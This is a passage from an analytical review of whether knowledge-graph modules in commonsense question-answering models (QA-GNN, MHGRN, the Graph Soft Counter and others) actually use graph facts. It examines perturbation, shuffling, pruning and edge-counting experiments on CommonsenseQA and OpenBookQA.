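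The most likely explanation is a low baseline. Raman and colleagues' text encoder scores only 62.00% on OpenBookQA without a graph, although their models with graphs score close to what Feng and colleagues reported for RoBERTa-large. Feng and colleagues' text-only score was 64.80%, exactly what RN scores with a vector of zeros in Raman and colleagues' experiments. If the baseline were Chan and colleagues' text-only score of 68.73%, there would be no graph gain for corruption to remove.

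Training may account for some of the rest. The text encoder and the graph module learn together, so the graph module could change what the encoder learns, for better or worse, even if the trained model doesn't use the module. Differences in tuning and random seeds could have the same effect. A test on a frozen model can't separate these effects, because they all occur before the model is frozen.

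The graph vector contributes little to accuracy. Out of 500 questions, RN answers ten more correctly with the true graph than with a vector of zeros, and MHGRN answers eight more. Differences this small are within the sampling error expected on this benchmark. They might even overstate the graph's contribution, since neither frozen network had learned to handle a vector of zeros.

Raman and colleagues instead infer from the same comparison that perturbed graphs still contain useful information beyond noise, because they all score higher than the zero and random vectors. The advantage over zeros is 1.8 to 2.5 points for RN and 0.6 to 1.3 for MHGRN. The inference could be right, but the edge-deletion results make it doubtful. With only ten edges left in the graph, RN scores 66.80%, the same as with the true graph and two points more than with zeros. It then has no triple to encode for nearly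 every question, so its graph vector should be close to constant across questions. The zero vector is constant too, and if two constant vectors can give scores two points apart, a two-point difference on this test is weak evidence that a graph contains useful information.

MHGRN may also get some help from the pretrained vector of the answer's concept, which is a kind of word knowledge and doesn't require any edges. It scores 67.60% with the right concept vectors and nearly all the edges removed, about 14 questions better than the 64.85% it scores with all the edges but random concept and relation vectors. However, random vectors are also unfamiliar input for a frozen model, so the difference could again be partly due to disturbance.

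True facts bring no measurable gain in accuracy when the model answers OpenBookQA questions. The model may still be using its graph, since gains and losses on individual questions could cancel out.

### What the learned policy can and cannot show

On CommonsenseQA, the policy's changes leave almost every fact in the graph implausible (an ATS of about 0.32), but the models still keep half of the gain. For example, the policy changed (print, Antonym, handwritten) to (print, NotDesires, handwritten). How much this result supports the claim that models don't use facts depends on how the policy chooses its changes.

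It alters one edge at a time. It picks a concept at random, then one of that concept's edges, then a new relation for that edge from a short list of those that lower ATS the most. One deep Q-network chooses the edge and another chooses the relation. A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns to estimate how much reward a choice will eventually bring. Both networks take as input a description of the graph as altered so far. Raman and colleagues produce it with an LSTM that reads the list of changes, rather than with the more obvious graph neural network, because graph encoders are what they are testing. The order of the changes doesn't affect the resulting graph, so they shuffle the list during training.

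The reward depends on the correct answers. For question answering, it is higher when the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the model's predictions and the true answers is lower. Since only one choice is correct, this divergence in its usual form equals the loss used to train the model. The search therefore tries to lower the same loss, but it changes the graph's labels while the model's parameters stay frozen.

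So the policy shows that a nonsensical graph can support half of the gain, but relation replacement shows that not all nonsensical graphs do. The two methods make a good comparison because their graphs are about equally implausible. For MHGRN, replacement has an ATS of 0.329 and an accuracy of 52.22%, while the policy has 0.314 and 55.52%. Raman and colleagues report that the policy's advantage over replacement is statistically significant over three runs.

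That advantage is evidence that the models respond to relation labels on CommonsenseQA. If MHGRN ignored them, the policy's choice of false relation would make no difference. On OpenBookQA, the policy's advantage is only 0.5 points for RN and 0.1 for MHGRN, which is consistent with the labels hardly mattering there.

The policy may also put useful signals into the graph. For example, a frozen model might score a choice higher when several Causes edges lead to it. A policy rewarded for correct answers could then learn to put Causes on the edges around concepts that are often correct. The resulting facts would be absurd to a person but would still help the model pick the correct answer.

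There is certainly enough room for such hints. The ConceptNet copy in Yasunaga and colleagues' system has about 2.5 million edges, and a choice between just two relations for each edge would store 2.5 million bits. The complete answer key to 1,241 questions with five choices each takes

1,241 × log₂ 5 ≈ 2,900 bits.

A policy that learns from occasional rewards is unlikely to store anything close to an answer key, and hints learned from some questions help with others only if the questions share concepts or patterns. But the policy needs to store very little to keep half the gain, which is only about 22 more correct answers than with no graph for RN and 26 for MHGRN. One could check for such hints by testing the altered graph only on questions whose concepts did not appear in any question used for the reward.

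The policy's result is still a problem for path explanations. If a model can keep part of its advantage with nonsensical labels, it may not be using the true labels according to their meaning either. The result is weaker evidence about how the model used the original graph, where no policy had chosen the labels to help it.

### How the authors interpret the results

In their conference slides, Raman and colleagues conclude that these models "do not use KG info in a way that makes sense to humans". This claim is narrower than saying that the models don't use the graph, and it seems about right for CommonsenseQA. The models lose their gain when the labels are swapped, so they use the labels somehow, but they recover part of the gain with labels that no person could use.

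Human readability is a questionable standard, though. A graph module uses AtLocation only as an index to select a matrix or a vector. If someone exchanged the names AtLocation and Causes throughout the graph before training, every affected fact would look false to a reader, but the module could learn exactly what it would have learned otherwise. A graph can therefore be unreadable and still contain all the original information. Relation swapping and replacement don't preserve all of it, but the policy might preserve some or add new information.

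The paper also suggests, more favourably, that the models may be robust to noise and able to use even a small amount of signal in a bad graph. That would be useful in practice, since clean graphs are expensive to make, but the results for the simple corruption methods give this interpretation little support. On CommonsenseQA, where the graph helps, simple corruption removes the benefit completely. On OpenBookQA, accuracy hardly changes, but that would also happen if the model got little from its graph.

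A third suggestion is meant to explain the few cases in which a perturbed graph beats the true one. ConceptNet contains some wrong relation labels, and Raman and colleagues think that changing relations at random sometimes corrects them. This can happen, but the results can be explained without it. RN's largest improvement on OpenBookQA, from 66.80% to 67.30%, amounts to two or three questions. The policy that produced it selects from the relations that a scoring program rates least plausible, so it is unlikely to repair errors. The true graph's ATS of 0.934 also suggests that few labels need correcting.

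### The same test on recommender systems

Raman and colleagues repeated the experiment on KGCN and RippleNet, two systems that recommend music and films using graphs of facts about the items. They measured AUC, the probability that a system ranks an item the user chose above one the user did not, so 50% is chance. The true graph raises AUC from 50.75% to about 56% for both systems on the music data (Last.FM), and from 91.30% to about 97% on the film data (MovieLens-20M). None of the three methods of changing the relations lowers AUC by more than 0.2 points. Changing the connections can lower it more. Rewiring hardly affects KGCN, but RippleNet keeps only 55% of its gain on music and 34% on films. Deletion removes almost all of KGCN's gain on music, and in the other three cases it lowers AUC below the score with no graph; RippleNet falls to 45.98% on music, below chance. When each item gets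 random neighbours, KGCN still scores 55.91% on music and 96.21% on films, so its gain seems to depend on items having neighbours, but not on which ones. RippleNet loses most of its gain in the same test, perhaps because it uses the direction of edges.

A larger study suggests that these differences between systems are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KG4RecEval*, tested ten recommenders, including KGCN and RippleNet, on four datasets. They distorted a growing share of the facts by replacing both items and the relation at random. Only KGIN became steadily worse as the distortion increased. The others kept 87% to 102% of their original score, which was based on how high the first suitable item appears in the list. In another test, they replaced the graph with a record of which users had chosen which items, which the systems already had. This lowered KGRec's score on film data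 from 0.672 to 0.533 but raised CFKG's score on Last.FM from 0.558 to 0.790. Unlike Raman and colleagues' frozen models, these recommenders could learn from the altered graphs, so KGRec's loss is unlikely to be just a reaction to unfamiliar input.

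## What happens when every question is given the wrong graph?

Raman and colleagues corrupted the graphs of frozen models, so they could not separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. Aglionby and Teufel avoid this problem by training new models on the wrong graphs. They shuffle the retrieved subgraphs between questions, so a question about a child at a desk might come with facts about foxes and hen houses. The facts are still true but irrelevant to the question.

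The experiment assumes that a path from the graph module can be a faithful explanation only if a large change to the module's input has a large effect on the model's behaviour. If the paths are faithful, shuffling the graphs should bring accuracy down to chance or below. If accuracy stays high, the text encoder must be able to find the answers without relevant facts from the graph.

Aglionby and Teufel test MHGRN and QA-GNN, both with RoBERTa-large as the text encoder. They train each model ten times per condition with different random seeds. They let training continue for up to 30 passes without improvement because the runs vary so much.

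### Training on wrong graphs is a different test from corrupting a trained model

The shuffling applies to the training questions as well as the test questions. Aglionby and Teufel (2022) explain in the notes to their code that one script creates datasets with swapped graphs and others train and evaluate the models on them. The paper's appendix lists separate training times for the shuffled condition, which are similar to the regular ones. For example, QA-GNN took 3,162 training steps on CommonsenseQA with shuffled graphs and 3,524 with the right ones.

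A model trained on shuffled graphs can learn to ignore them and rely on the text. Its accuracy shows how well the same architecture can do without relevant facts. It is a better-controlled baseline than the text encoder alone because it has the same parts, number of parameters and training settings as the model with the right graphs.

But the result is weaker evidence of what a normally trained model does. Such a model may rely on its graphs even where the wording of a question would be enough, in which case swapping the graphs after training would lower its accuracy. A second model, trained on shuffled graphs, would learn to use the wording instead, without losing accuracy.

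If models are equally accurate with right and wrong graphs, they don't need relevant facts to reach that accuracy, though a model trained on relevant facts may still use them. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that the architecture allows the text encoder to do all the reasoning, and this follows from their results. They also think the text encoder probably does most of the reasoning in the normally trained models. That is plausible, but a direct test would be to train a model on the right graphs and swap in wrong ones only at test time.

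### The unmodified models lose almost nothing

The ± figures below are standard deviations across the ten runs. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. These intervals account for variation between training runs but not sampling error.

| Model and benchmark | Right graphs (%) | Shuffled graphs (%) | Advantage of right graphs | 95% interval |
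|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | 70.26 ± 1.02 | 69.72 ± 0.53 | +0.54 | −0.2 to 1.3 |
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 69.71 ± 0.73 | 69.07 ± 0.91 | +0.64 | −0.1 to 1.4 |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | 62.98 ± 3.03 | 65.24 ± 2.90 | −2.26 | −5.0 to 0.5 |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 65.98 ± 2.48 | 65.50 ± 1.68 | +0.48 | −1.5 to 2.5 |

On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN answered about seven more of the 1,241 questions correctly with the right graphs than with the wrong ones, and MHGRN about eight more. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN did better with the wrong graphs. Aglionby and Teufel found none of the four differences statistically significant.

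They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole sets of scores and not just their averages. Let F(x) be the share of runs with the right graphs that score x or less, and G(x) the same share for runs with shuffled graphs. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|, taken over all scores x.

If every run in one set beats every run in the other, D is 1. With ten runs in each set, D must reach 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, because 0.6 just misses (p = 0.052). For two bell curves of equal width, the true D reaches 0.7 only when their averages are about two standard deviations apart. So the test will often miss a real difference of one point on CommonsenseQA or three points on OpenBookQA.

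The lack of a significant difference is thus weak evidence that the graphs have no effect at all. The confidence intervals are more informative. In these runs on CommonsenseQA, they are consistent with a benefit of about one point from relevant facts, but they exclude the gains that the original papers reported, which were 4.7 points for QA-GNN and 2.4 for MHGRN.

### There was little graph gain to lose

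The retrained models were also less accurate than the published ones. On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN scored 3.2 points lower than Yasunaga and colleagues reported, and MHGRN scored 1.4 points lower than Feng and colleagues reported. On OpenBookQA, the shortfalls were 4.8 and 0.9 points. If the graph did not make the retrained models more accurate in the first place, there was no gain for shuffling to remove.

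The shuffling paper has no text-only baseline, but Aglionby and Teufel (2022) report one from a different set of experiments in *Identifying relevant common sense information in knowledge graphs*. Their RoBERTa-large without a graph averaged 69.53% on CommonsenseQA and 62.07% on OpenBookQA over three runs. Compared with this baseline, the right graphs add only 0.7 points for QA-GNN and 0.2 for MHGRN on CommonsenseQA. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a QA-GNN that actually scored 73.4% would do equally well when trained on irrelevant graphs. Chan and colleagues did get a 3.5-point gain from MHGRN on this benchmark, so the low scores in the shuffling paper may be due to how the models were trained.

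On OpenBookQA, models trained on shuffled graphs beat the same baseline by 3.2 points (QA-GNN) and 3.4 points (MHGRN). Facts about unrelated questions can hardly have helped. As with Raman and colleagues' OpenBookQA results, the likely explanations are a low baseline, which here is the average of only three runs, and an effect of joint training on the text encoder.

This casts doubt on the gains from graphs in the other set of experiments, where MHGRN scored 67.73% and QA-GNN 67.07% on OpenBookQA, both at least five points above the baseline. Each score is the best result from five subgraph sizes. Averaged over all five sizes, the models scored 65.2% and 65.8%, almost the same as with shuffled graphs.

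### Removing the text encoder's routes to the answer

Aglionby and Teufel then make two changes that force the model to rely more on its graph module. First, they remove the text vector from the final network, so that the answer has to come from the graph module. In QA-GNN, this means removing both the text encoder's direct output and the final vector of the context node, which leaves only the pooled graph vector. Second, they keep this change and also freeze the text encoder, so that it can't learn the task. Without task training, RoBERTa-large scored just above chance on these benchmarks.

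They retrain the models ten times after each change. The results are in percent.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, right | CommonsenseQA, shuffled | OpenBookQA, right | OpenBookQA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, text vector removed | 64.68 ± 1.42 | 60.68 ± 2.26 | 52.36 ± 10.12 | 53.66 ± 6.75 |
| QA-GNN, text encoder also frozen | 30.46 ± 1.19 | 19.50 ± 1.32 | 40.70 ± 2.36 | 25.26 ± 2.28 |
| MHGRN, text vector removed | 24.66 ± 0.79 | 19.64 ± 1.12 | 42.56 ± 6.60 | 31.96 ± 13.18 |
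| MHGRN, text encoder also frozen | 24.45 ± 0.68 | 19.76 ± 1.31 | 41.04 ± 2.37 | 36.00 ± 10.11 |

After either change, models score significantly higher with the right graphs than with shuffled ones in all but two cases. The exceptions, both on OpenBookQA, are QA-GNN after the first change and MHGRN after the second. So the graph modules can make some use of relevant subgraphs when the text encoder can't supply the answer, but they do it poorly. The best frozen model gets 41% on OpenBookQA, where guessing gets 25%.

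QA-GNN still scores 60.68% on CommonsenseQA, even though every graph is irrelevant and its final network receives only the pooled graph vector. The information must come from the text through the context node, which sends messages to the concepts. After five rounds of messages, the vector for "fox" can contain what the text encoder computed about "schoolroom", and pooling passes this to the final network, so it hardly matters which concepts are in the graph. When the text encoder is frozen, the context node has no useful information to pass on, and accuracy drops to 19.50%.

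In MHGRN, the text vector has no node and only sets attention weights. The text encoder can therefore emphasise parts of the graph but can't add its own content, so it has little to emphasise when the graph is irrelevant. This explains why MHGRN falls to chance on CommonsenseQA after the first change and why freezing the encoder makes no significant difference afterwards. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that MHGRN's design is the better starting point for faithful explanations.

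A text encoder that influences the graph module only through attention weights may still be able to pass its answer to the final network. It could put more weight on one kind of path for choices it scores as likely to be correct and on another kind for the rest, and the final network could learn to use this difference even when the facts are irrelevant. On OpenBookQA with shuffled graphs, MHGRN averages 31.96% accuracy with a standard deviation of 13 points. Eight runs near chance and two near 57% would produce those figures, so the encoder may have learned to pass on its answer this way in a few runs.

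The large spread also matters for a result that Aglionby and Teufel call anomalous, the rise from 31.96% to 36.00% when the encoder is frozen. They suggest that random graphs give the encoder a noisy training signal and that freezing protects it. But with standard deviations of 13 and 10 points, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 4-point rise could be due to chance.

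One can also disconnect the text encoder from a model that has already been trained. Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, do this without retraining and count how often the answer stays the same. On the CommonsenseQA test questions, it does so for 51.0% of MHGRN's answers, 40.7% of GreaseLM's and 39.8% of QA-GNN's. On OpenBookQA the figures are 73.0%, 62.7% and 45.5%. (The paper's text gives QA-GNN's first figure as 75.7%, but the improvement it reports from that starting point matches the 39.8% in its table.)

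Random answers would agree with the model only 20% or 25% of the time, so the graph side of these trained models appears to contain some information about the answer. MHGRN's 73.0% agreement is especially high. The full model has 67.4% accuracy on OpenBookQA, so if only 27% of answers change, at least 40% of all its answers must still be correct. Agreement could also be low for a reason unrelated to the graph, because removing a trained network's text input causes the same kind of disturbance as in Raman and colleagues' frozen models.

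### Do the subgraphs contain anything useful?

MHGRN scores only 24.66% on CommonsenseQA when it has the right graphs but no text vector in the final network. Aglionby and Teufel suggest that the module may be unable to learn from a graph under these conditions, or that the subgraphs may contain little that helps to pick the answer. They prefer the second explanation because the same module reaches 42.56% on OpenBookQA, so it seems able to learn.

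Low accuracy with the right graphs does suggest that the graphs hold little information this module can use, because training pushes a module with no other source of answers to use whatever is there. But Aglionby and Teufel put chance at 25% for both benchmarks, and on CommonsenseQA it is 20%, which is also where the shuffled models end up. MHGRN's score is therefore almost 5 points above chance, or about 58 questions.

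QA-GNN gets more from the same source than MHGRN does. With a frozen text encoder, it scores 30.46% on CommonsenseQA, about 130 more correct answers than guessing would give. Some of this gain could come from the question text, since QA-GNN's relevance scores also come from a language model. Even so, the subgraphs may contain more useful information than MHGRN's result implies.

The argument from OpenBookQA is also shaky. With a frozen encoder and shuffled graphs, MHGRN averages 36.00% there, 11 points above chance, and relevant facts can't explain that margin. Part of its 42.56% with the right graphs may come from the same unknown source. Aglionby and Teufel describe the subgraphs as more suitable for CommonsenseQA than for OpenBookQA, but their results suggest the opposite.

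In *Knowledge graphs for common-sense scientific question answering*, Aglionby and Teufel (2021) provide better evidence that the choice of graph matters. They gave QA-GNN different graphs for WorldTree, a set of four-choice school science questions, and made the same two changes to the model. They built one graph, MOntCS, from tables of facts that WorldTree's creators had judged necessary for answering the questions. They generated another automatically from the same tables by making each row and each cell a node. The scores are averages of four runs.

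| Graph | Full QA-GNN (%) | Text vector removed | Text encoder also frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOntCS | 62.69 | 56.49 | 46.93 |
| Automatic version of the same tables | 55.77 | 49.14 | 35.14 |
| ConceptNet | 61.73 | 54.67 | 29.90 |

With the text encoder frozen, QA-GNN is 17 points more accurate with the tailored graph than with ConceptNet. Its graph module can therefore do much better than it does with ConceptNet, at least when someone has collected the relevant facts in advance. In the full model, the advantage shrinks to one point because the text encoder already answers most of the questions that the graph would help with.

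The automatic graph is built from the same tables as MOntCS but scores 12 points lower, so the arrangement of the facts matters too. Aglionby and Teufel also removed MOntCS's structural edges, which link a compound such as "living thing" to the words it contains. These edges contain no scientific facts, but removing them lowered the frozen model's accuracy from 46.93% to 39.81%. Without them, the retrieval step finds different subgraphs, and messages can pass along fewer paths.

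The way facts are retrieved may also limit how much ConceptNet helps. Aglionby's doctoral thesis, *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*, scores facts by whether they appear in explanations of similar questions. Graphs selected this way give up to 39% higher accuracy than those selected by the standard method.

### What the shuffling test measures

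Aglionby and Teufel describe shuffling as a proxy for faithfulness and accept that it may lead to conclusions that are too strong or too weak for some of the modified models. They tested two models of one general type, and another architecture might suit faithful explanations better. They also acknowledge that their changes greatly reduce accuracy, but consider faithful explanations worth pursuing anyway.

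Their measure has another weakness. They treat an explanation as more faithful the closer the model's accuracy with shuffled graphs is to chance. But a model with a frozen text encoder and irrelevant graphs has almost no way to find the correct answers, so it should score near chance whatever its graph module does with relevant facts. MHGRN does very well by this standard on CommonsenseQA, even though it gets three quarters of the questions wrong with the right graphs. The gap in accuracy between right and shuffled graphs is more informative, because it shows how much the model gains from the relevant subgraph.

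Even a large gap doesn't show how the model uses the graph, because shuffling changes the concepts, the facts, the number of edges and the mix of relations all at once. QA-GNN's 11-point advantage with a frozen encoder could come from chaining facts, from matching the answer's concept vector to the question, or from correct answers tending to have more connections.

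## Can a simple counter of edges replace the graph module?

If correct answers tend to have more connections in the knowledge graph, a module could gain accuracy just by counting edges. Wang and colleagues tested this by building a module that can do little more than count edges. It gives each edge a number that depends only on the relation and on where the two concepts come from (the question, the answer or neither), then adds up the numbers. It has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph module, and scores slightly higher than QA-GNN on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

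They arrived at this design by first finding out how much of the existing modules they could take away.

### What pruning removes from a graph module

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to zero. Wang and colleagues used sparse variational dropout, a method that other researchers had developed to make networks smaller. In ordinary training each weight is a single number. Under this method it is a bell curve with mean θ and variance αθ², and the network draws a value from the curve when it uses the weight. Training adjusts θ and α to reduce

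expected cross-entropy loss + KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) ).

The cross-entropy loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In the second term, q(w) stands for the bell curves and p(w) for a prior distribution that favours noisy weights. This term shrinks as α grows, so training makes each weight as noisy as it can without losing too much accuracy. Weights that matter have to stay precise, because noise in them would raise the first term, but α keeps growing for the rest. That much noise would still disturb the network, so training also moves the θ of these weights towards zero. It does this fast enough that αθ² goes to zero too, and the weights can then be deleted without affecting the network.

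The quantity α also has a meaning in ordinary dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If a weight is off for a fraction p of the time, then α = p/(1 − p), so an α of 19 corresponds to a weight that is off 95% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to all the linear layers in the graph modules of KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN, trained the models on CommonsenseQA, and recorded what share of each layer's weights remained. In all three, the layer that reads the pretrained concept vectors lost nearly all its weights. In QA-GNN, the layer for the relevance scores could also be removed. The layers that compute attention kept few of their weights, especially in the first three rounds of message passing, while the layer that computes the content of the messages kept somewhat more. Apart from the final scoring layer, the edge encoder kept the largest share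 of its weights. It is a small network that receives the relation on an edge and the type of the concept at each end.

The pruned models were at least as accurate as the originals. In-house test accuracy rose from 69.01% to 70.48% for KagNet, from 71.11% to 72.66% for MHGRN, and from 73.41% to 73.57% for QA-GNN. The unpruned scores match the published ones exactly, so some of the improvement may come from retraining the models under different conditions. Pruning can also help by keeping a large module from overfitting the 8,500 training questions.

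The pruning study shows that a model can learn to do without the initial concept vectors. This is a weaker claim than the one in Wang and colleagues' conference slides, which conclude that the vectors are "not used" in the reasoning process. Training pushed these models to discard weights throughout, and, as with the shuffled graphs, a model trained in the usual way might still use the vectors. Pruning left the edge encoder in place, which is still quite informative because the encoder's weights were subject to the same pressure.

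### A module with one number per edge

The Graph Soft Counter keeps the edge encoder but removes almost everything else, including concept vectors, relevance scores and attention weights. Wang and colleagues distinguish four types of node (the context node, question concepts, answer concepts and others) and 38 types of edge. The edge types are the 17 merged relations and the two links from the context node to question and answer concepts, each counted in both directions. The encoder turns each edge's type and its two node types into one number between 0 and 1. Every AtLocation edge from a question concept to an answer concept therefore gets the same number in every question.

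Two rounds of addition follow, which contain no trainable parameters:

1. Every node starts at 0.
2. The counter adds to each edge's value the current value of the node it comes from.
3. Each node's new value is the sum of the values on its incoming edges.
4. The counter repeats steps 2 and 3 once, and the value of the context node becomes the graph score.

The model adds this graph score to a score that RoBERTa-large computes from the text, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

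Suppose that all edge values are 1, and that the context node is joined to one question concept and one answer concept. In the first round, the context node gets 1 from each of its two edges, for a total of 2, and each concept gets 1. In the second round, each edge into the context node contributes its own value of 1 plus the 1 at the concept it comes from. The context node therefore gets 2 + 2, and the graph score is 4.

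Adding an edge between the two concepts raises the score to 6. In the first round, each concept gets 1 from the context node and 1 from the other concept, for a total of 2. In the second round, the context node gets 3 from each concept. The increase is the same whether the new edge joins "child" to "schoolroom" or "child" to "volcano".

In general, if the graph has n concepts, all joined to the context node, and m edges between them, then with all values set to 1

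graph score = 2n + 2m.

Each concept counts twice because its link to the context node runs in both directions, and so does each edge between concepts. With learned values, the score is

graph score = Σ_v [ e(c,v) + e(v,c) + Σ_u e(v,u) ],

where c is the context node, v runs over the concepts joined to it, u runs over the concepts joined to v, and e is the value of an edge in the given direction. So the two rounds amount to a weighted count. They don't chain facts, although two rounds of message passing in a normal graph neural network could. If an edge leads from "child" to some concept and another leads from that concept to "schoolroom", the counter adds their values exactly as it would if they had no concept in common.

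Edge values are never negative, so an extra edge can never lower an answer's score, even if its relation is Antonym. The counter can at most learn to give a type of edge a value near zero.

Edges between two question concepts also have no influence on the answer. All five choices share the question's concepts, apart from any that an answer also contains, so these edges add the same amount to every total. Wang and colleagues publish the counter's edge values as evidence that it is interpretable. Types with higher values can contribute more to the graph score, as they say, but the nine highest values all belong to edges between two question concepts, which don't affect the choice between answers. The highest of these is 0.96, for Desires (in its inverse direction). The highest value for an edge between a question concept and an answer concept is 0.31, for the relation "is". The choice depends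 on how many edges of each type each answer's own concepts have.

### How accurate is the counter?

The table compares the counter with the text encoder alone and with QA-GNN. AristoRoBERTa is the encoder that also reads science facts.

| Graph module | Trainable parameters | CommonsenseQA, in-house test (%) | OpenBookQA, RoBERTa-large | OpenBookQA, AristoRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.69 ± 0.56 | 64.80 ± 2.37 | 78.40 ± 1.64 |
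| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41 ± 0.92 | 67.80 ± 2.75 | 82.77 ± 1.56 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.48 ± 0.41 | 70.33 ± 0.81 | 86.67 ± 0.46 |

Of 1,241 CommonsenseQA questions, the counter answers about 13 more correctly than QA-GNN. That lead is roughly one standard error, which is too small to show that counting is better. On the official CommonsenseQA test, the counter scores 76.2% and QA-GNN 76.1%, a difference of one question. The counter cannot tell one concept from another, so if it does about as well as QA-GNN, then QA-GNN's accuracy is no evidence that QA-GNN does anything more complicated than count.

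On OpenBookQA, the size of the gain again depends on the baseline. The counter scores 5.5 points above the published text-only result, but only 1.6 points, or eight questions, above the 68.73% that Chan and colleagues got from RoBERTa-large without a graph. The gain with AristoRoBERTa is larger, at 8.3 points, but it is also measured against a single published baseline.

The source of the counter's gain is easier to identify than the source of QA-GNN's. Part of QA-GNN's gain could come from text knowledge that passes through its graph module, whereas the counter's graph score uses text only to choose the concepts. The counter's 5.8-point gain on CommonsenseQA must therefore come from the edges, unless the text encoder trained better in these runs.

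Wang and colleagues also built a cruder version that counts how often each combination of relation and node types occurs in the subgraph and gives the counts to a two-layer network, without message passing. This hard counter scored 73.62 ± 0.12% on CommonsenseQA with one-hop counts and 74.13 ± 0.08% with two-hop counts. The second hop added half a point, or six questions. This improvement may be real, but it is too small to show that longer connections help.

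Retrieving more of the graph didn't help either. The counter did best when the subgraph contained only the concepts named in the question and the answer, usually fewer than 32. It scored 74.40% with up to 32 nodes, 73.93% with 64, 72.78% with 128 and 73.89% with 256. These differences are mostly within the variation between runs, so the extra nodes may be harmless, but their lack of benefit matters for the claim about reasoning. In the question about the child at a desk, "classroom" appears in neither the question nor the answer choice "schoolroom". The counter's best version would never receive it, so it could not use the path from "child" through "classroom" to "schoolroom" even if it could chain facts.

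### Other researchers get similar results with counts

*Great Truths are Always Simple* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to an independent replication. In their analysis of QA-GNN, the graph module alone answered no more than 60% of the CommonsenseQA development questions correctly, while the text encoder alone answered at least 70%. When they studied the graph module by itself, its performance held up even after they compressed each concept's pretrained vector to a single number, but it fell significantly when they removed a considerable share of the edges. These results agree with the pruning study, which used a different method.

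Their replacement for the graph module, called SAFE, counts paths. For each answer choice it lists every path of up to two edges from a question concept to an answer concept, and then removes the names of the concepts. The schoolroom path becomes

question –AtLocation→ other –RelatedTo→ answer.

A small network gives every such pattern p a value x_p, which is the same for all questions. The graph score is Σ_p f_p x_p, where f_p is the frequency of pattern p among the paths. A second small network rescales this score before the model adds it to the text score. The graph side has 4,700 parameters.

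SAFE scores 74.03% on CommonsenseQA and 69.20% on OpenBookQA, where it reaches 87.13% with AristoRoBERTa. Unlike the Graph Soft Counter, SAFE uses patterns that record that two edges meet at a concept, yet it does no better on CommonsenseQA. Recording that a chain exists, but not its content, seems to add nothing to counting the edges.

Jiang and colleagues also tried weaker text encoders on OpenBookQA. With BERT-large, SAFE scored 59.20%, hardly different from 59.00% without a graph. The graph neural networks and the Relation Network all scored lower than BERT-large alone, four of the five by more than ten points. Large modules may do worse than counters partly because they are harder to train. If so, the counter's success reflects the difficulty of training on a few thousand questions as much as any limit on what a graph neural network could learn in principle.

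*Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced by Graph-Text Alignment for Commonsense Question Answering* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the Graph Soft Counter that Wang and colleagues' paper does not include. With 80% of the CommonsenseQA training questions, the counter scores 73.82%, against 70.99% for QA-GNN and 68.47% for the text encoder alone. With 20%, the counter leads by more, scoring 65.83% against 50.15% for QA-GNN and 58.47% for the text encoder. But with 10%, it scores 35.07%, below the text encoder's 42.84%. A module with 3,000 parameters shouldn't need many examples, so the text encoder probably failed to train properly in some of these runs.

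The counter adds less to the text-only score on other benchmarks. On SocialIQA, which is about social situations, it adds 0.4 points to 78.25%. On PIQA, which asks about handling physical objects, it adds 0.9 points to 77.53%. On RiddleSense, a set of riddles, it adds 3.4 points to 60.72%. QA-GNN gains less than the counter on all three, and on SocialIQA it scores slightly below the text encoder. So counting also does as well as QA-GNN outside the two main benchmarks, but on SocialIQA neither module improves much on the text encoder.

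### Have later modules beaten the counter?

Several later systems have higher reported accuracy than the Graph Soft Counter. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) present one of them, QAT, in *Relation-Aware Language-Graph Transformer for Question Answering*. Peng and colleagues list the other scores below, including those of their own system, SEPTA. All the systems use RoBERTa-large, and the margins are in percentage points.

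| System | CommonsenseQA, in-house test (%) | Margin over counter | OpenBookQA (%) | Margin over counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HamQA | 73.91 | −0.57 | 71.12 | +0.79 |
| SAFE | 74.03 | −0.45 | 69.20 | −1.13 |
| GreaseLM | 74.20 | −0.28 | 68.80 | −1.53 |
| JointLK | 74.43 | −0.05 | 70.34 | +0.01 |
| DHLK | 74.68 | +0.20 | 72.20 | +1.87 |
| SEPTA | 74.78 | +0.30 | 72.33 | +2.00 |
| QAT | 75.4 | +0.9 | 71.2 | +0.9 |
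| DRAGON | 76.00 | +1.52 | 72.00 | +1.67 |

The largest margin is 19 questions on CommonsenseQA and 10 on OpenBookQA. Training the same system again can change its score by a similar amount. *EEE-QA* (2024) reports 73.57% for a rerun of GreaseLM on CommonsenseQA, compared with the published 74.20%. That difference of 0.63 points is larger than most margins in the CommonsenseQA column.

The systems with the biggest margins also have advantages unrelated to reasoning over a graph. DRAGON is trained further on a large collection of books, learning to fill in missing words. Without the missing-word task, it scores 73.80% and 66.40%, below the counter on both benchmarks. DHLK looks up definitions of key concepts in dictionaries. SEPTA gives its text encoder ten relevant facts as ordinary sentences, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 0.27 points when Peng and colleagues replaced its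 graph network with the older RGCN.

SEPTA beats the counter on some of the other benchmarks, by 2.5 points on PIQA and by 3.6 on RiddleSense (36 of 1,021 questions). These margins are hard to attribute to chance, and they show that something beyond edge counts is useful there. But SEPTA reads facts as text, so the text encoder may well be the part that uses them.

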